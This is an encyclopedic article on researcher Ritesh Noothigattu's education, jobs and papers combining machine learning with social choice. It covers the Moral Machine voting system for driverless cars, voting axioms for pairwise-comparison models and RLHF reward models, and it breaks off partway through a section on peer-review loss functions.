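# Ritesh Noothigattu: research on machine learning and social choice, and later career

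## Education, career and published papers

Ritesh Noothigattu is a machine learning researcher. Between 2017 and 2021 he published a series of papers, nearly all with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University, on how a computer can learn what many people prefer and turn those preferences into one decision. The work combines machine learning, which can predict a person's choices from examples of earlier ones, with social choice, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences into a collective decision. His best-known paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), concerns driverless cars that cannot avoid a crash. It uses 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website to build a system that picks the outcome those people would collectively find least bad.

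### Education and employment

Noothigattu studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi from 2012 to 2016, with a research internship at Adobe in Bengaluru in the summer of 2015. He then went to Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning Department for a PhD. During those years he interned in research at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center (May to August 2018) and in software engineering at Google (June to August 2019). From November 2020 to September 2022 he was an algorithm developer at Hudson River Trading, a quantitative trading firm in New York. He was then a machine learning and data engineer at Verkada in California from February 2023 to March 2024. Since April 2024 he has been an applied scientist at Uber in San Francisco.

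These dates come from Stackforce, a site that lists technology workers by skill and has a copy of a profile in his own words. The copy lists two years and two months at Uber, so it dates from around the middle of 2026. His papers support the academic part of the record, since they give Delhi and Carnegie Mellon as his affiliations. The jobs after the PhD have no second source, as neither the original profile nor a confirming page from any of the three employers has been found.

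Sources give different years for Noothigattu's thesis, *Machine Learning and Multiagent Preferences*. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, dates it to 2021, but *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*, a list on ODBMS.org, has it under 2020. The profile also ends his PhD in 2020, and he started in trading that November, which fits the earlier date. DBLP's date may be when the thesis was catalogued. Both listings give only the author, title and year, not his adviser or committee.

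### The nine papers

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists nine by Noothigattu. Ariel Procaccia, a specialist in social choice and fair division who was then at Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote seven of them.

Three of the nine papers are about combining judgments. Noothigattu developed the driverless-car system with Procaccia, Pradeep Ravikumar of Carnegie Mellon and a group at the MIT Media Lab that included Iyad Rahwan. A 2018 paper with Nika Haghtalab and Procaccia is about giving some voters more weight than others. In a 2019 paper, he, Anson Kahng, Min Kyung Lee, Christos-Alexandros Psomas and Procaccia worked out when it is safe to let learned models of people vote in their place. Two other papers, on pairwise comparisons (2020, with Dominik Peters and Procaccia) and peer review (2021, with Nihar Shah and Procaccia), evaluate statistical methods by the standards of voting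 theory. Two more are about machines that infer what people want from how they behave. He wrote the 2019 Pac-Man paper with eight co-authors, including Francesca Rossi, and a 2021 paper on learning from several teachers with Tom Yan and Procaccia. Of the remaining two papers, one is on fairness and the other is on symmetry in probability models. He also co-wrote WeBuildAI, a 2019 study of food donation that the index omits.

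No interview or talk in which Noothigattu gives his own views has been found. He is the sole author of his thesis, but he wrote all nine papers with others, so an opinion in one of them belongs to all its authors.

The earliest paper, *Non-Count Symmetries in Boolean & Multi-Valued Prob. Graphical Models* (Anand, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017), presents a way to speed up calculations with probabilistic graphical models and is unrelated to voting. Such a model gives the probability of every combination of values of its variables, and calculations with it become much slower as variables are added. One remedy is to find combinations that must have the same probability and handle them together. Existing algorithms did this by swapping variables, so they could match two combinations only if both had the same number of ones. The 2017 method removed that limit by swapping pairs of a variable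 and a value. For example, if the joint probability of two yes-or-no variables depends only on whether they agree, "both no" and "both yes" can be equally likely, but swapping the variables doesn't turn one into the other. The new method can match them by swapping "the first is no" with "the second is yes". In the paper's experiments, a sampling method that used the extra symmetries substantially outperformed existing ones. According to a footnote, most of the work was done while Noothigattu was at Delhi. His three co-authors continued this research without him in *Block-Value Symmetries in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2018).

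*Envy-Free Classification* (2018), by Balcan, Travis Dick, Noothigattu and Procaccia, applies an idea from the theory of dividing goods to programs that decide which credit card or advertisement a person sees. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If *h(x)* is what the program gives person *x*, and *u(x, ·)* is how much *x* values an outcome, the program is envy-free when *u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′))* for all people *x* and *x′*. By this test, Bob can fairly get a card with higher fees than Alice's if he prefers his own, perhaps because its rewards suit him better. The best-known rival definition, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires similar treatment for similar people, and so needs a measure of how similar any two people are. Noothigattu and his co-authors doubt that anyone can supply one. Their test instead requires information about what people want,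 which they think machines can learn. For advertisements they suggest the click-through rate as a stand-in, which is convenient, though a click shows interest more readily than benefit.

Most of the paper is about how many people a company needs to sample. The company can check for envy only among the customers it has data on, but would like the result to hold for the rest. The authors prove that with no restriction on the program, the necessary sample can grow exponentially with the number of features that describe a person. With ten features, half a million people are too few in some cases. If the program is a random mixture of simple deterministic ones, a sample roughly proportional to the complexity of those simple programs is enough. The best deterministic envy-free program can also be arbitrarily worse for the company than the best randomized one. *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*,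 a tutorial hosted at the University of Toronto, credits the definition to this paper and makes the same point about deterministic programs.

### Voting rules and axioms

A small example can illustrate the few ideas behind the rest of his research. Five neighbours have to choose whether an empty plot becomes a park, a library or a pool. Three rank the park first, the library second and the pool last. The other two rank the library first, the pool second and the park last.

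A voting rule turns people's rankings into a winner or a collective ranking. Plurality, the rule familiar from most elections, counts only first places, so the park wins by three to two. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and the option with the highest total wins. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. On the same rankings, the library now wins with 7 points to the park's 6 and the pool's 2, because every neighbour ranks it first or second.

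Theorists choose between rules using axioms, which are properties that a rule for combining preferences should satisfy on every input. Neutrality means that the rule treats all options alike. Monotonicity means that a winner still wins if some voters move it up in their rankings. Plurality and the Borda count satisfy both. Condorcet consistency is more demanding. It requires the rule to choose any option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. The Borda count fails this axiom because it does not choose the park, which beats both the library and the pool by three to two.

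A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. The Borda count also fails this test. If one supporter of the park falsely ranks the library last, the library drops to 6 points and a tie. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic rule under which three or more options can win is either open to such manipulation or a dictatorship of one voter. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, uses this result and Arrow's impossibility theorem to explain why no perfect voting rule exists for three or more options. Anyone who builds a voting system therefore has to decide which axioms to give up.

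Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017) argue in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* that voters should sometimes have unequal weight, unlike in the work described above. They consider groups that vote repeatedly on matters with a measurable outcome, such as engineers choosing a prototype or investors choosing companies. Voters who backed good choices in the past get more weight in the next vote. The aim is for the group to do nearly as well, on average, as its single best member, whom nobody can identify until afterwards.

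This is possible under any voting rule if the scheme may draw the weights at random. With *n* voters and *T* rounds, the group's total shortfall grows no faster than √(*T* ln *n*), up to a constant, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. (If the group learns only how its chosen option turned out, the bound is √(*Tn* ln *n*).) Weights determined by past performance alone would be easier to explain to the voters, but under majority rule a tiny change in weights can change the winner, and the loss may go from zero to the maximum. The authors prove that under a deterministic voting rule such weights work only if the rule returns the same winner whatever ranking the voters unanimously share, which no sensible rule does. They can work under some randomized rules, such as one that draws the winner with probability proportional to its Borda points, but not under a rule that satisfies a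 probabilistic form of Condorcet consistency.

### Learning what people prefer

Voting rules require rankings, but people can rank only a few things, and nobody can rank every possible road accident. It is easier to collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person says which of two options is better, and fit a model that predicts the missing answers.

The usual choice is a random utility model, in which each option has a hidden value and people choose by that value plus random noise. The noise explains why people disagree, and why one person may answer the same question differently on another day. Option *x* then beats option *y* with probability

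*P(x beats y) = F(value of x − value of y)*,

where *F* is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the values are equal. With normally distributed noise this is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Noothigattu and colleagues give each option's noise a variance of ½, so that the difference between two options has a variance of 1 and *F* is the standard normal curve. A difference of 1 in value then means that the better option wins about 84 percent of comparisons, and a difference of 2 about 98 percent. The Bradley–Terry model has a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and there a difference of 1 gives about 73 percent.

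The hidden values have to be estimated from the data. The standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the values that make the observed answers most probable. If 84 of 100 people prefer the library to the pool and there is no other data, the best fit puts the library's value about 1 above the pool's.

With more options, the result of one comparison can affect the model's prediction for another. Suppose each of the five neighbours answers all three pairwise questions. The park beats the library 3–2 and the pool 3–2, while the library beats the pool 5–0. Fitting the Thurstone–Mosteller model to these fifteen answers gives the library the highest value, about 0.2 above the park and nearly 1 above the pool. The model therefore predicts that the library will beat the park in about 59 percent of comparisons, although three of the five neighbours preferred the park. This happens because each option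 has a single value, so the library's 5–0 win over the pool also raises its predicted share against the park.

The fitted order is library, park, pool, the same as the Borda order. The two match because, when every pair receives the same number of comparisons, maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by how many comparisons they won, which is what Borda points count. Stanford's later chapter connects the Borda count to Direct Preference Optimization, a method of training language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers.

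## A voting system built from Moral Machine judgments

### The premise and the data

Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to choose between lives, so a programmer has no agreed principle to build into a driverless car. Noothigattu and colleagues propose using public opinion instead. They extend a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and others, which suggested that models of people's moral values could vote, and that one person's peculiar mistakes would have little effect in a large group. Noothigattu's team intends the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid harm and the law does not settle what to do.

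The judgments come from the Moral Machine, a website built to study how people think about such dilemmas. A visitor sees 13 in a session. In each, the car's brakes have failed and the visitor picks one of two outcomes. One dilemma is a choice between pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, and passengers including a male executive, an elderly couple and a girl. Some dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as old against young, and others put random characters on each side. The data contain 18 million comparisons, about 14 per visitor.

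The system describes every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty each count one type of character, such as pregnant women, male athletes or dogs. The other three record whether the group is in the car or on the road, whether it is crossing legally, and how many characters it contains in total.

### From 1.3 million models to one

Each voter gets a model with one weight per feature. If *x* is the list of features and *βᵢ* the list of voter *i*'s weights, the value of an outcome is *βᵢ · x*, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. The Thurstone–Mosteller model then gives the probability of each answer:

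*P(voter i prefers x to z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))*,

where *Φ* is the standard normal curve. Maximum likelihood chooses the weights. The logarithm of the likelihood is concave, so a computer cannot get stuck on a false peak, and this makes it practical to fit more than a million models.

Fourteen answers are too few to determine 23 weights. Usually many sets of weights reproduce all of a voter's answers, and scaling up any such set makes those answers more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. The fitting method the paper describes has no penalty on large weights to prevent this. The next step averages the voters' weights, so voters with larger weights affect the average more.

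That step replaces all the models with a single summary model, whose weights are the plain average of the voters' weights. The average can be computed in advance, whereas a car about to crash has no time to poll a million models. Ideally the summary would produce the same mix of rankings as the whole electorate, but there is no convenient formula for that mix, so Noothigattu and his co-authors match values instead. They prove that the average weights bring the summary's value for every option as close as possible to the average of the voters' values, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Matching average values loses information about disagreement, because an option that half the voters love and half hate can end up with the same value as one that leaves everybody indifferent.

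When a dilemma arises, the car computes the summary value of each available outcome and picks the highest.

### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The authors use a theorem to justify calling this a voting system, even though its final calculation doesn't look like a vote. In the example of the five neighbours, plurality chose the park and the Borda count chose the library, so a designer would normally have to pick a rule and defend it. But on the rankings that the summary model generates, every monotonic and neutral rule selects the option with the highest value, either alone or as a joint winner. Most familiar rules, including those two, meet both conditions.

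The proof relies on a relation called swap-dominance. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking with *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. With a third option *c*, for instance, "*a*, *c*, *b*" must be at least as common as "*b*, *c*, *a*". In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option with a higher average value always swap-dominates one with a lower average value, because the noise has the same spread for every option. Votes in a real electorate may not follow this pattern. Among the neighbours, three rank park, library, pool and nobody ranks library, park, pool, which favours the park. But two rank library, pool, park and nobody ranks park, pool, library, which favours the library. Neither option swap-dominates the other, so the voting rules can disagree.

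Suppose *a* swap-dominates *b*, but some monotonic and neutral rule picks *b* and rejects *a*. Pair off rankings that are identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Every ranking left over has *a* above *b*. In each of these, move *b* up to just below *a*, then move *a* down to *b*'s old position. Under a monotonic rule, neither move can turn *a* into a winner. But the result is the original electorate with *a* and *b* exchanged, and since the rule picked *b* before, neutrality requires it to pick *a* now, which is a contradiction. The rule therefore cannot pick *b* without also picking *a*.

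The same approach also yields a property called stability, which means that removing losing options does not change the winner. The Borda count lacks this property in general. If half the voters rank five options *x, u, v, y, w* and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*, then *x* wins, but *y* wins once *u* and *v* are removed. This cannot happen with the summary model, because the Borda order always follows the values. Without stability, a car that meets many different sets of options would make choices that look plainly inconsistent.

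### A case where the summary overrules the voters

The theorem concerns the rankings that the summary model generates, which can differ from those of the voters it summarizes. In a constructed example, 60 percent of voters care only about sparing pedestrians, with weights (1, 0), and 40 percent care only about sparing passengers, with weights (0, 1). Outcome *x* spares one more pedestrian than outcome *z* but two fewer passengers, so *x − z* = (1, −2).

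The averaged weights are (0.6, 0.4). They give *x* a score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 relative to *z*, so the system picks *z*. If the individual models vote instead, the first group chooses *x* with probability *Φ*(1), about 84.1 percent, and the second with probability *Φ*(−2), about 2.3 percent. In total, *x* gets about 51.4 percent of the vote and wins. Switching to another common voting rule would not change this result, because with two options plurality, the Borda count and the others are all equivalent to a majority vote.

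The case for *z* is that it spares one more life overall, and the minority prefers it twice as strongly as the majority prefers *x*. Adding up values takes that strength into account, unlike a vote. But the model infers strength only from how consistently people answer, and defending *z* on these grounds means defending the averaging of values, which the theorem about voting rules does not support.

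Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that summarizing the electorate with a small mixture of models might be an improvement. A mixture could keep the two blocs in the example separate. Their theorem would no longer apply, though, and they leave open how a car could combine the models quickly enough.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and his coauthors first tested the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The simulation used 20 voters, ten features and five options per dilemma. A result counted as accurate if the Borda winner under the fitted weights matched the winner under the true ones. Accuracy was 84.3 percent with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent with 100. With 20 features, which is closer to the Moral Machine's 23, accuracy fell to 74.6 and 88.2 percent respectively. Since real visitors answered about 14 questions, many individual models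 are probably poor.

In a separate simulation of the averaging step, the summary's choice matched the voters' in up to 93.9 percent of cases as the electorate grew. But the simulated voters' weights were all scattered around one common centre, so the test included no opposed blocs like those in the example, where averaging is more likely to go wrong.

On the Moral Machine data the agreement was higher, at 98.2 percent with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. The authors repeatedly drew a random voter and then a random ranking from that voter's model, applied the Borda count to the sample, and compared the winner with the summary's choice on 3,000 test dilemmas. The result is good evidence that the averaging step rarely changes the outcome. But the sample and the summary use the same fitted weights, so the agreement could be just as high if those weights misrepresented the voters. The figures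 do not measure how often the system matches people's real choices or whether its choices are morally right.

Noothigattu and his coauthors explain that they could not repeat the first test on real data because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would jointly decide. They could still have hidden some of each visitor's answers and tried to predict them. Kim and colleagues later tested predictions on the same data.

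### Objections the authors anticipated

Visitors to a website may know little about the dilemmas or click through them quickly. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out when the system combines the models. That is reasonable for errors in different directions, but averaging will not remove a misconception that most visitors share. The researchers also point to their food-donation project, where a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome answered much more carefully.

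On the shortage of answers, they cite a technique that Kim and colleagues used. It assumes that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. The technique predicted comparisons more accurately, but it makes the model of someone who gave few answers depend heavily on what other people think.

The choice of features is harder to defend. "A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" questions whether gender and profession should affect who lives and who dies. It also acknowledges that its description of outcomes is too coarse, since it leaves out how likely and how severe each injury is. Deleting gender from the model would be easy, but somebody would first have to decide that gender is not a matter for voting, and the system was supposed to do without that sort of moral principle. Noothigattu and his coauthors plan to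 add legal and ethical principles over time and use the learned model only where those principles give no answer. This would help with gender in any country whose law forbids the distinction, but it also makes the vote less central than the paper's title suggests.

### Minorities and strategic answers

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examine how averaging affects a minority. They consider two groups, each made up of people with the same preferences, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one. Only the direction of the average arrow matters, because it determines which of two options scores higher. If dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of disputed cases decided the minority's way depends on how far the average arrow turns from the majority's arrow towards the minority's.

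In the example of pedestrians and passengers, the two arrows are 90 degrees apart and the average turns 33.7 degrees, so a minority of 40 percent prevails in about 37 percent of disputes. If the arrows were 150 degrees apart, it would prevail in about 26 percent. Feffer and colleagues show that the minority always gets less than its proportional share, and that the gap widens as the groups disagree more. But proportionality is a demanding standard. If each group votes as a bloc, the minority loses every dispute under majority voting, so averaging honest answers treats it comparatively well.

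That advantage disappears when people answer strategically. Suppose the majority in the example reports weights of about (0.75, −0.67), as if it wanted passengers to die. The minority's honest (0, 1) then offsets the negative weight, and the average points in exactly the direction the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. Whenever the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed, there may be no equilibrium.

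Their analysis assumes that people can report weights directly and know how large each group is. The Moral Machine site existed to study human judgment, so visitors had little reason to exaggerate. An organized group would have a reason to exaggerate if a carmaker announced that it would use the next round of answers.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which uses the weights of one person chosen at random, encourages honesty and gives each group its proportional share, but it leaves a life-and-death decision to a stranger's opinions. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and they recommend debate alongside any vote.

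### Public opinion and moral justification

Other critics object to using votes at all. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a talk at Oxford, the philosopher Hubert Etienne called the approach behind the Moral Machine "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation" and described theories of computational social choice as a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022) summarizes Etienne's paper of the same name, in which he argues that the Moral Machine began as a description of what people believe and that the voting system turned this description into instructions. He also objects that the respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave first reactions without reasons. Etienne holds that adding up uninformed beliefs cannot produce reasoned knowledge, and that people should settle such questions by arguing about them. He adds that a car is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility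 breaks when it makes the choice.

Rigley finds the distinction between describing and prescribing the most compelling part of Etienne's argument, and is less convinced by the broader case against autonomous vehicles. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the values that Kim and colleagues inferred from the same data. Classical utilitarians want to maximize something that is good in itself, whereas these values measure only what people prefer. The same is true of the averaged weights, so a high score does not amount to a utilitarian justification.

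Noothigattu and colleagues can accept much of this, since they offer social agreement as a substitute for moral truth. Their strongest argument is that a car with failed brakes will do something, and its designers need some basis for deciding what. Etienne would leave the decision to human drivers, which does not work for a vehicle without one. Even so, a poll of website visitors is not necessarily the best basis for the decision.

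The Moral Machine data can also inform policy debates, which requires much less of the data than choosing whom a car should hit. A member of the project told CNRS News that the aim was to anticipate public reactions, such as the likely outrage if a car sacrificed a child to protect an adult, and not to make lawmakers give in to popular wishes. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) also asks how such preferences could inform policy.

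### Do linear models capture moral choices?

Even a system meant only to reflect people's opinions needs models that represent those opinions well. The linear model assumes that each feature counts separately and in proportion, so a second child adds exactly as much weight as the first. Recent studies have tested this assumption on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their choices. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some, for instance, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others weighted a feature differently depending on the rest of the case. Four people changed their minds during the interview about what was relevant, and six expressed uncertainty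 about their judgments. Keswani and colleagues name the driverless-car system among the linear models their findings call into question. They had chosen two of the three comparisons used in the interviews because participants in an earlier study often changed their answers to them, so ordinary cases might produce less hesitation.

These departures from the linear model have little effect on prediction. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models that first apply a learned rule to each feature, such as a threshold, and then add up the results. They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people in two earlier kidney studies and tested it on answers they had held back. Simple logistic models, which are closely related to the linear Thurstone–Mosteller model, predicted 90 percent of choices in one study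 and 89 percent in the other, while the new models predicted 90 percent in both.

The models differ in what they show about a person's reasoning. For one participant, Cousins and colleagues found that going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two, and that extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. The logistic model captured neither rule, although its accuracy for that person was nearly the same, at 76 percent against 78.

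This is encouraging evidence that a linear model can predict people's choices, but the kidney cases had only four or five features per patient, whereas the Moral Machine models had to learn 23 weights from about 14 answers. A linear model can also go wrong in cases unlike those it was trained on. For example, it would give a patient with six dependents a large advantage over a patient with one, even if the person it models regards the two as equal.

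## Testing learned preferences against voting axioms

A model that predicts people's choices well can still combine them badly. In two later papers, Noothigattu and his co-authors treat a statistical method as a voting rule and ask which axioms it satisfies. The first tests maximum likelihood as a way to combine pairwise comparisons. The second uses axioms to choose a formula for measuring error, which machine learning researchers often choose ad hoc.

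### Four axioms for pairwise comparisons

A random utility model describes one person whose judgments are noisy. In practice, researchers often fit a single model to many people's pooled answers, as Freedman and colleagues did after asking online workers which of two patients should get a kidney. The statistical case for maximum likelihood is weaker when people disagree on principle, because their differences are not just noise. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia look for a different justification by treating the fitted order of the options as an election result and testing it against four axioms.

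Pareto efficiency applies when option *a* wins most of its direct comparisons with option *b* and, against every other option, has more wins and fewer losses than *b*. The fitted value of *a* must then be at least as high as that of *b*. Maximum likelihood satisfies this axiom. If a fit put *a* below *b*, swapping their values would make the observed answers more probable, so it could not have been the best fit.

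Monotonicity requires that an extra answer in favour of *a* over *b* never lowers *a* or raises *b* relative to any other option. Maximum likelihood satisfies this too, but the proof is harder because moving *a* and *b* can also move the other options. With three options, the proof holds *a* at zero, and the extra answer can then only move *b* down. The best position for *c* depends on the positions of *a* and *b*, not on how often *a* beat *b*, and it moves in the same direction as *b*. So *c* cannot rise, and *a* does not fall relative to *b* or *c*. The general proof requires the logarithm of the curve *F* to bend downwards, as it does in both the Thurstone–Mosteller and the Bradley–Terry models.

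Referees for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, questioned how much these two guarantees are worth. One called the Pareto condition too strict. If *a* beats *b* 100 times to 1, but a third option beats *a* 100 times and *b* 99 times, the axiom doesn't apply, although *a* clearly belongs above *b*. Another disputed that monotonicity gives people an incentive to take part. In games with Elo ratings, a strong player can expect to lose points by playing if the rating model underestimates the role of luck. That objection concerns the player being compared, not the person answering the question, but an answer can have side effects for the voter too. In one of the paper's simulations, extra answers about *b* and *c* reverse the order of *a* and *d*.

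Maximum likelihood fails the other two axioms. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on each pair form a single ranking, the fitted order matches it. Separability requires that if *a* ranks above *b* in the fits to two separate datasets, it also ranks above *b* in the fit to the combined data.

### Why a majority can lose

In the paper's example, *a* beats *b* by 3 to 2, *a* beats *c* by 3 to 2, and *b* beats *c* by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is *a*, *b*, *c*. The fitted Thurstone–Mosteller values are 0 for *a*, about 0.22 for *b* and about −0.75 for *c*, so the model's ranking is *b*, *a*, *c*.

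| Pair | Observed share | Difference that fits this pair exactly | Fitted difference | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 60% | 0.25 | −0.22 | 41% |
| *a* over *c* | 60% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 77% |
| *b* over *c* | 91% | 1.34 | 0.97 | 83% |

No set of values can fit all three pairs. If *a* is 0.25 above both *b* and *c*, then *b* and *c* must be equal, but the comparisons between them put them 1.34 apart. The fitted values are a compromise, and misstating a narrow 3–2 result reduces the probability of the data less than misstating a lopsided 10–1 result. The preference for *b* over *a* is slight, however. The best fit that does not put *b* above *a* gives them equal values and makes the data only about 11 percent less probable. In the example of the five neighbours, the park likewise lost to the library because of the library's lopsided win over the pool.

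Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how common such failures are by sampling three-option datasets uniformly from those with a consistent majority ranking. The Thurstone–Mosteller model violated majority consistency in 17.8 percent of them and Bradley–Terry in 16.6 percent. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry agrees with the Borda count, so its exact rate is one sixth. These rates depend on the uniform sampling. If a random utility model generated the answers and there were enough of them, both the majorities and the fitted model would agree with the hidden values. A violation in a large dataset therefore suggests that the model does not describe the voters.

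The counterexample for separability uses two datasets. In both, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4. The first also has *c* beating *b* by 100 to 1, and the second has *b* beating *a* by 100 to 1. When fitted to either dataset alone, the model scores *a* slightly higher than *c*. In the combined data, *c* is far ahead of *b* and *b* is far ahead of *a*, so the model scores *c* about 2 higher than *a*, even though *a* beats *c* by 12 to 8. With three options, the Thurstone–Mosteller model violates separability for about 1.5 percent of random pairs of datasets, and the rate rises with more options.

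Noothigattu and his co-authors do not regard either failure as fatal. They consider Pareto efficiency and monotonicity essential, because a method without them does not accurately reflect the answers it is given. Separability and pairwise majority consistency are less universally desirable, and established voting rules cannot satisfy both either. Among rules that take rankings, only those that award points by position, such as the Borda count, are separable, and none of these satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The authors concede, however, that their counterexamples may point to settings where random utility models are inappropriate. An obvious example is a decision in which a narrow majority has a right to prevail, since strong agreement on another pair could override that majority in the fitted model.

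### Reward models for language models

The same question later arose for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from many people's comparisons of its answers. The reward commonly comes from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons by maximum likelihood. Ge, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that this procedure can reverse even a unanimous preference.

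This does not contradict the 2020 theorem, because the two papers study different models. In the 2020 model, each option's value could be set independently. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so Ge and colleagues compute the reward as a weighted sum of features, as the driverless-car system does for outcomes. The 2020 proof swaps the values of two options without changing the others. This is usually impossible with a weighted sum, since changing the weights can affect every reward.

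Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one voter. Three answers have features (1, 0) for *a*, (0, 0) for *b* and (−0.1, 0.1) for *c*. The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), so the voter values the answers at 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and prefers *c* to *b*. The fitted reward must have a weight vector of length one. Two of the three comparisons involve *a* and depend mostly on the first feature. The comparison of *b* with *c* has little effect on the fit because their features are so close. The best-fitting weights are about (1, 0.06), which give *c* a reward of −0.09 and put it below *b*.

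Without the limit on length, the fit would get this voter's order right. But when voters disagree, large weights make some of their choices very improbable, so disagreement also limits the weights. In the counterexample by Ge and colleagues, two blocs of voters agree on only one pair of answers, and the fitted reward ranks that pair the opposite way.

Majority consistency fails as well. Ge and colleagues contrast this with the 2020 result, which they say depends on unequal numbers of comparisons. The neighbours' example shows that the failure does not depend on them, since every pair there received five answers. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF is majority-consistent if a single evaluator labels each comparison. No pair can then have a lopsided result, such as 10–1, that outweighs a narrow 3–2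 result elsewhere.

As a remedy, Ge and colleagues adapt Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others each beats in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both axioms if a linear reward can reproduce each voter's ranking. They present it as a theoretical contribution and do not claim that it trains better language models.

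Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward does not guarantee unanimity if the rule stays the same. Even with three voters, unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are suitably bounded. However, the counterexamples use more answers as the degree or width grows, and the theorems do not estimate how often failures occur. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

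Hollender and Kraiczy also find a condition on the data that restores unanimity for linear rewards. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, provided at least two voters differ. Uniform directions alone are not enough. A developer could equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly might require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Majority consistency fails even under these conditions, though they doubt that it is desirable there, because with two blocs it would make the reward jump from one bloc's view to the other's as soon as their shares crossed one half.

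Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead measure how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but it can never put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction, called slack, to each answer's linear reward and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms. They break any cycle among the majorities by dropping enough of the majority requirements. They also note an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, which they say can be corrected.

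Slack does not help with answers outside the dataset, so in practice only the linear part can score them. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. The researchers tested it, 500 questions at a time, on rankings of four AI-written statements by groups of five people. The linear part reversed 1.39 percent of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51 percent for a linear Bradley–Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44 and 2.24 percent. These are errors on the preferences used for fitting, which the new method penalizes directly, so they do not show how well either model would rank new answers.

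### Choosing a loss function for peer review

In the second paper, the voters are scientists who review conference submissions. Each reviewer scores a paper on criteria such as originality and technical quality, then gives an overall recommendation. One reviewer may reject a highly original paper for its thin experiments when most of the field would have welcomed it. The philosopher Carole Lee calls such differences in weighting commensuration bias. In 2013, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tried to remove them by telling reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and 1 on none. Under this rule, a dull paper could qualify because it was clearly written. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

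Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2021), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, learn the conversion from the reviews themselves. They look for one function *f* that turns criteria scores into a recommendation and comes as close as possible to what all the reviewers recommended. The only restriction is that higher criteria scores may never lower the recommendation. If reviewer *i* gives paper *a* the criteria scores *xᵢₐ* and the recommendation *yᵢₐ*, the function minimizes

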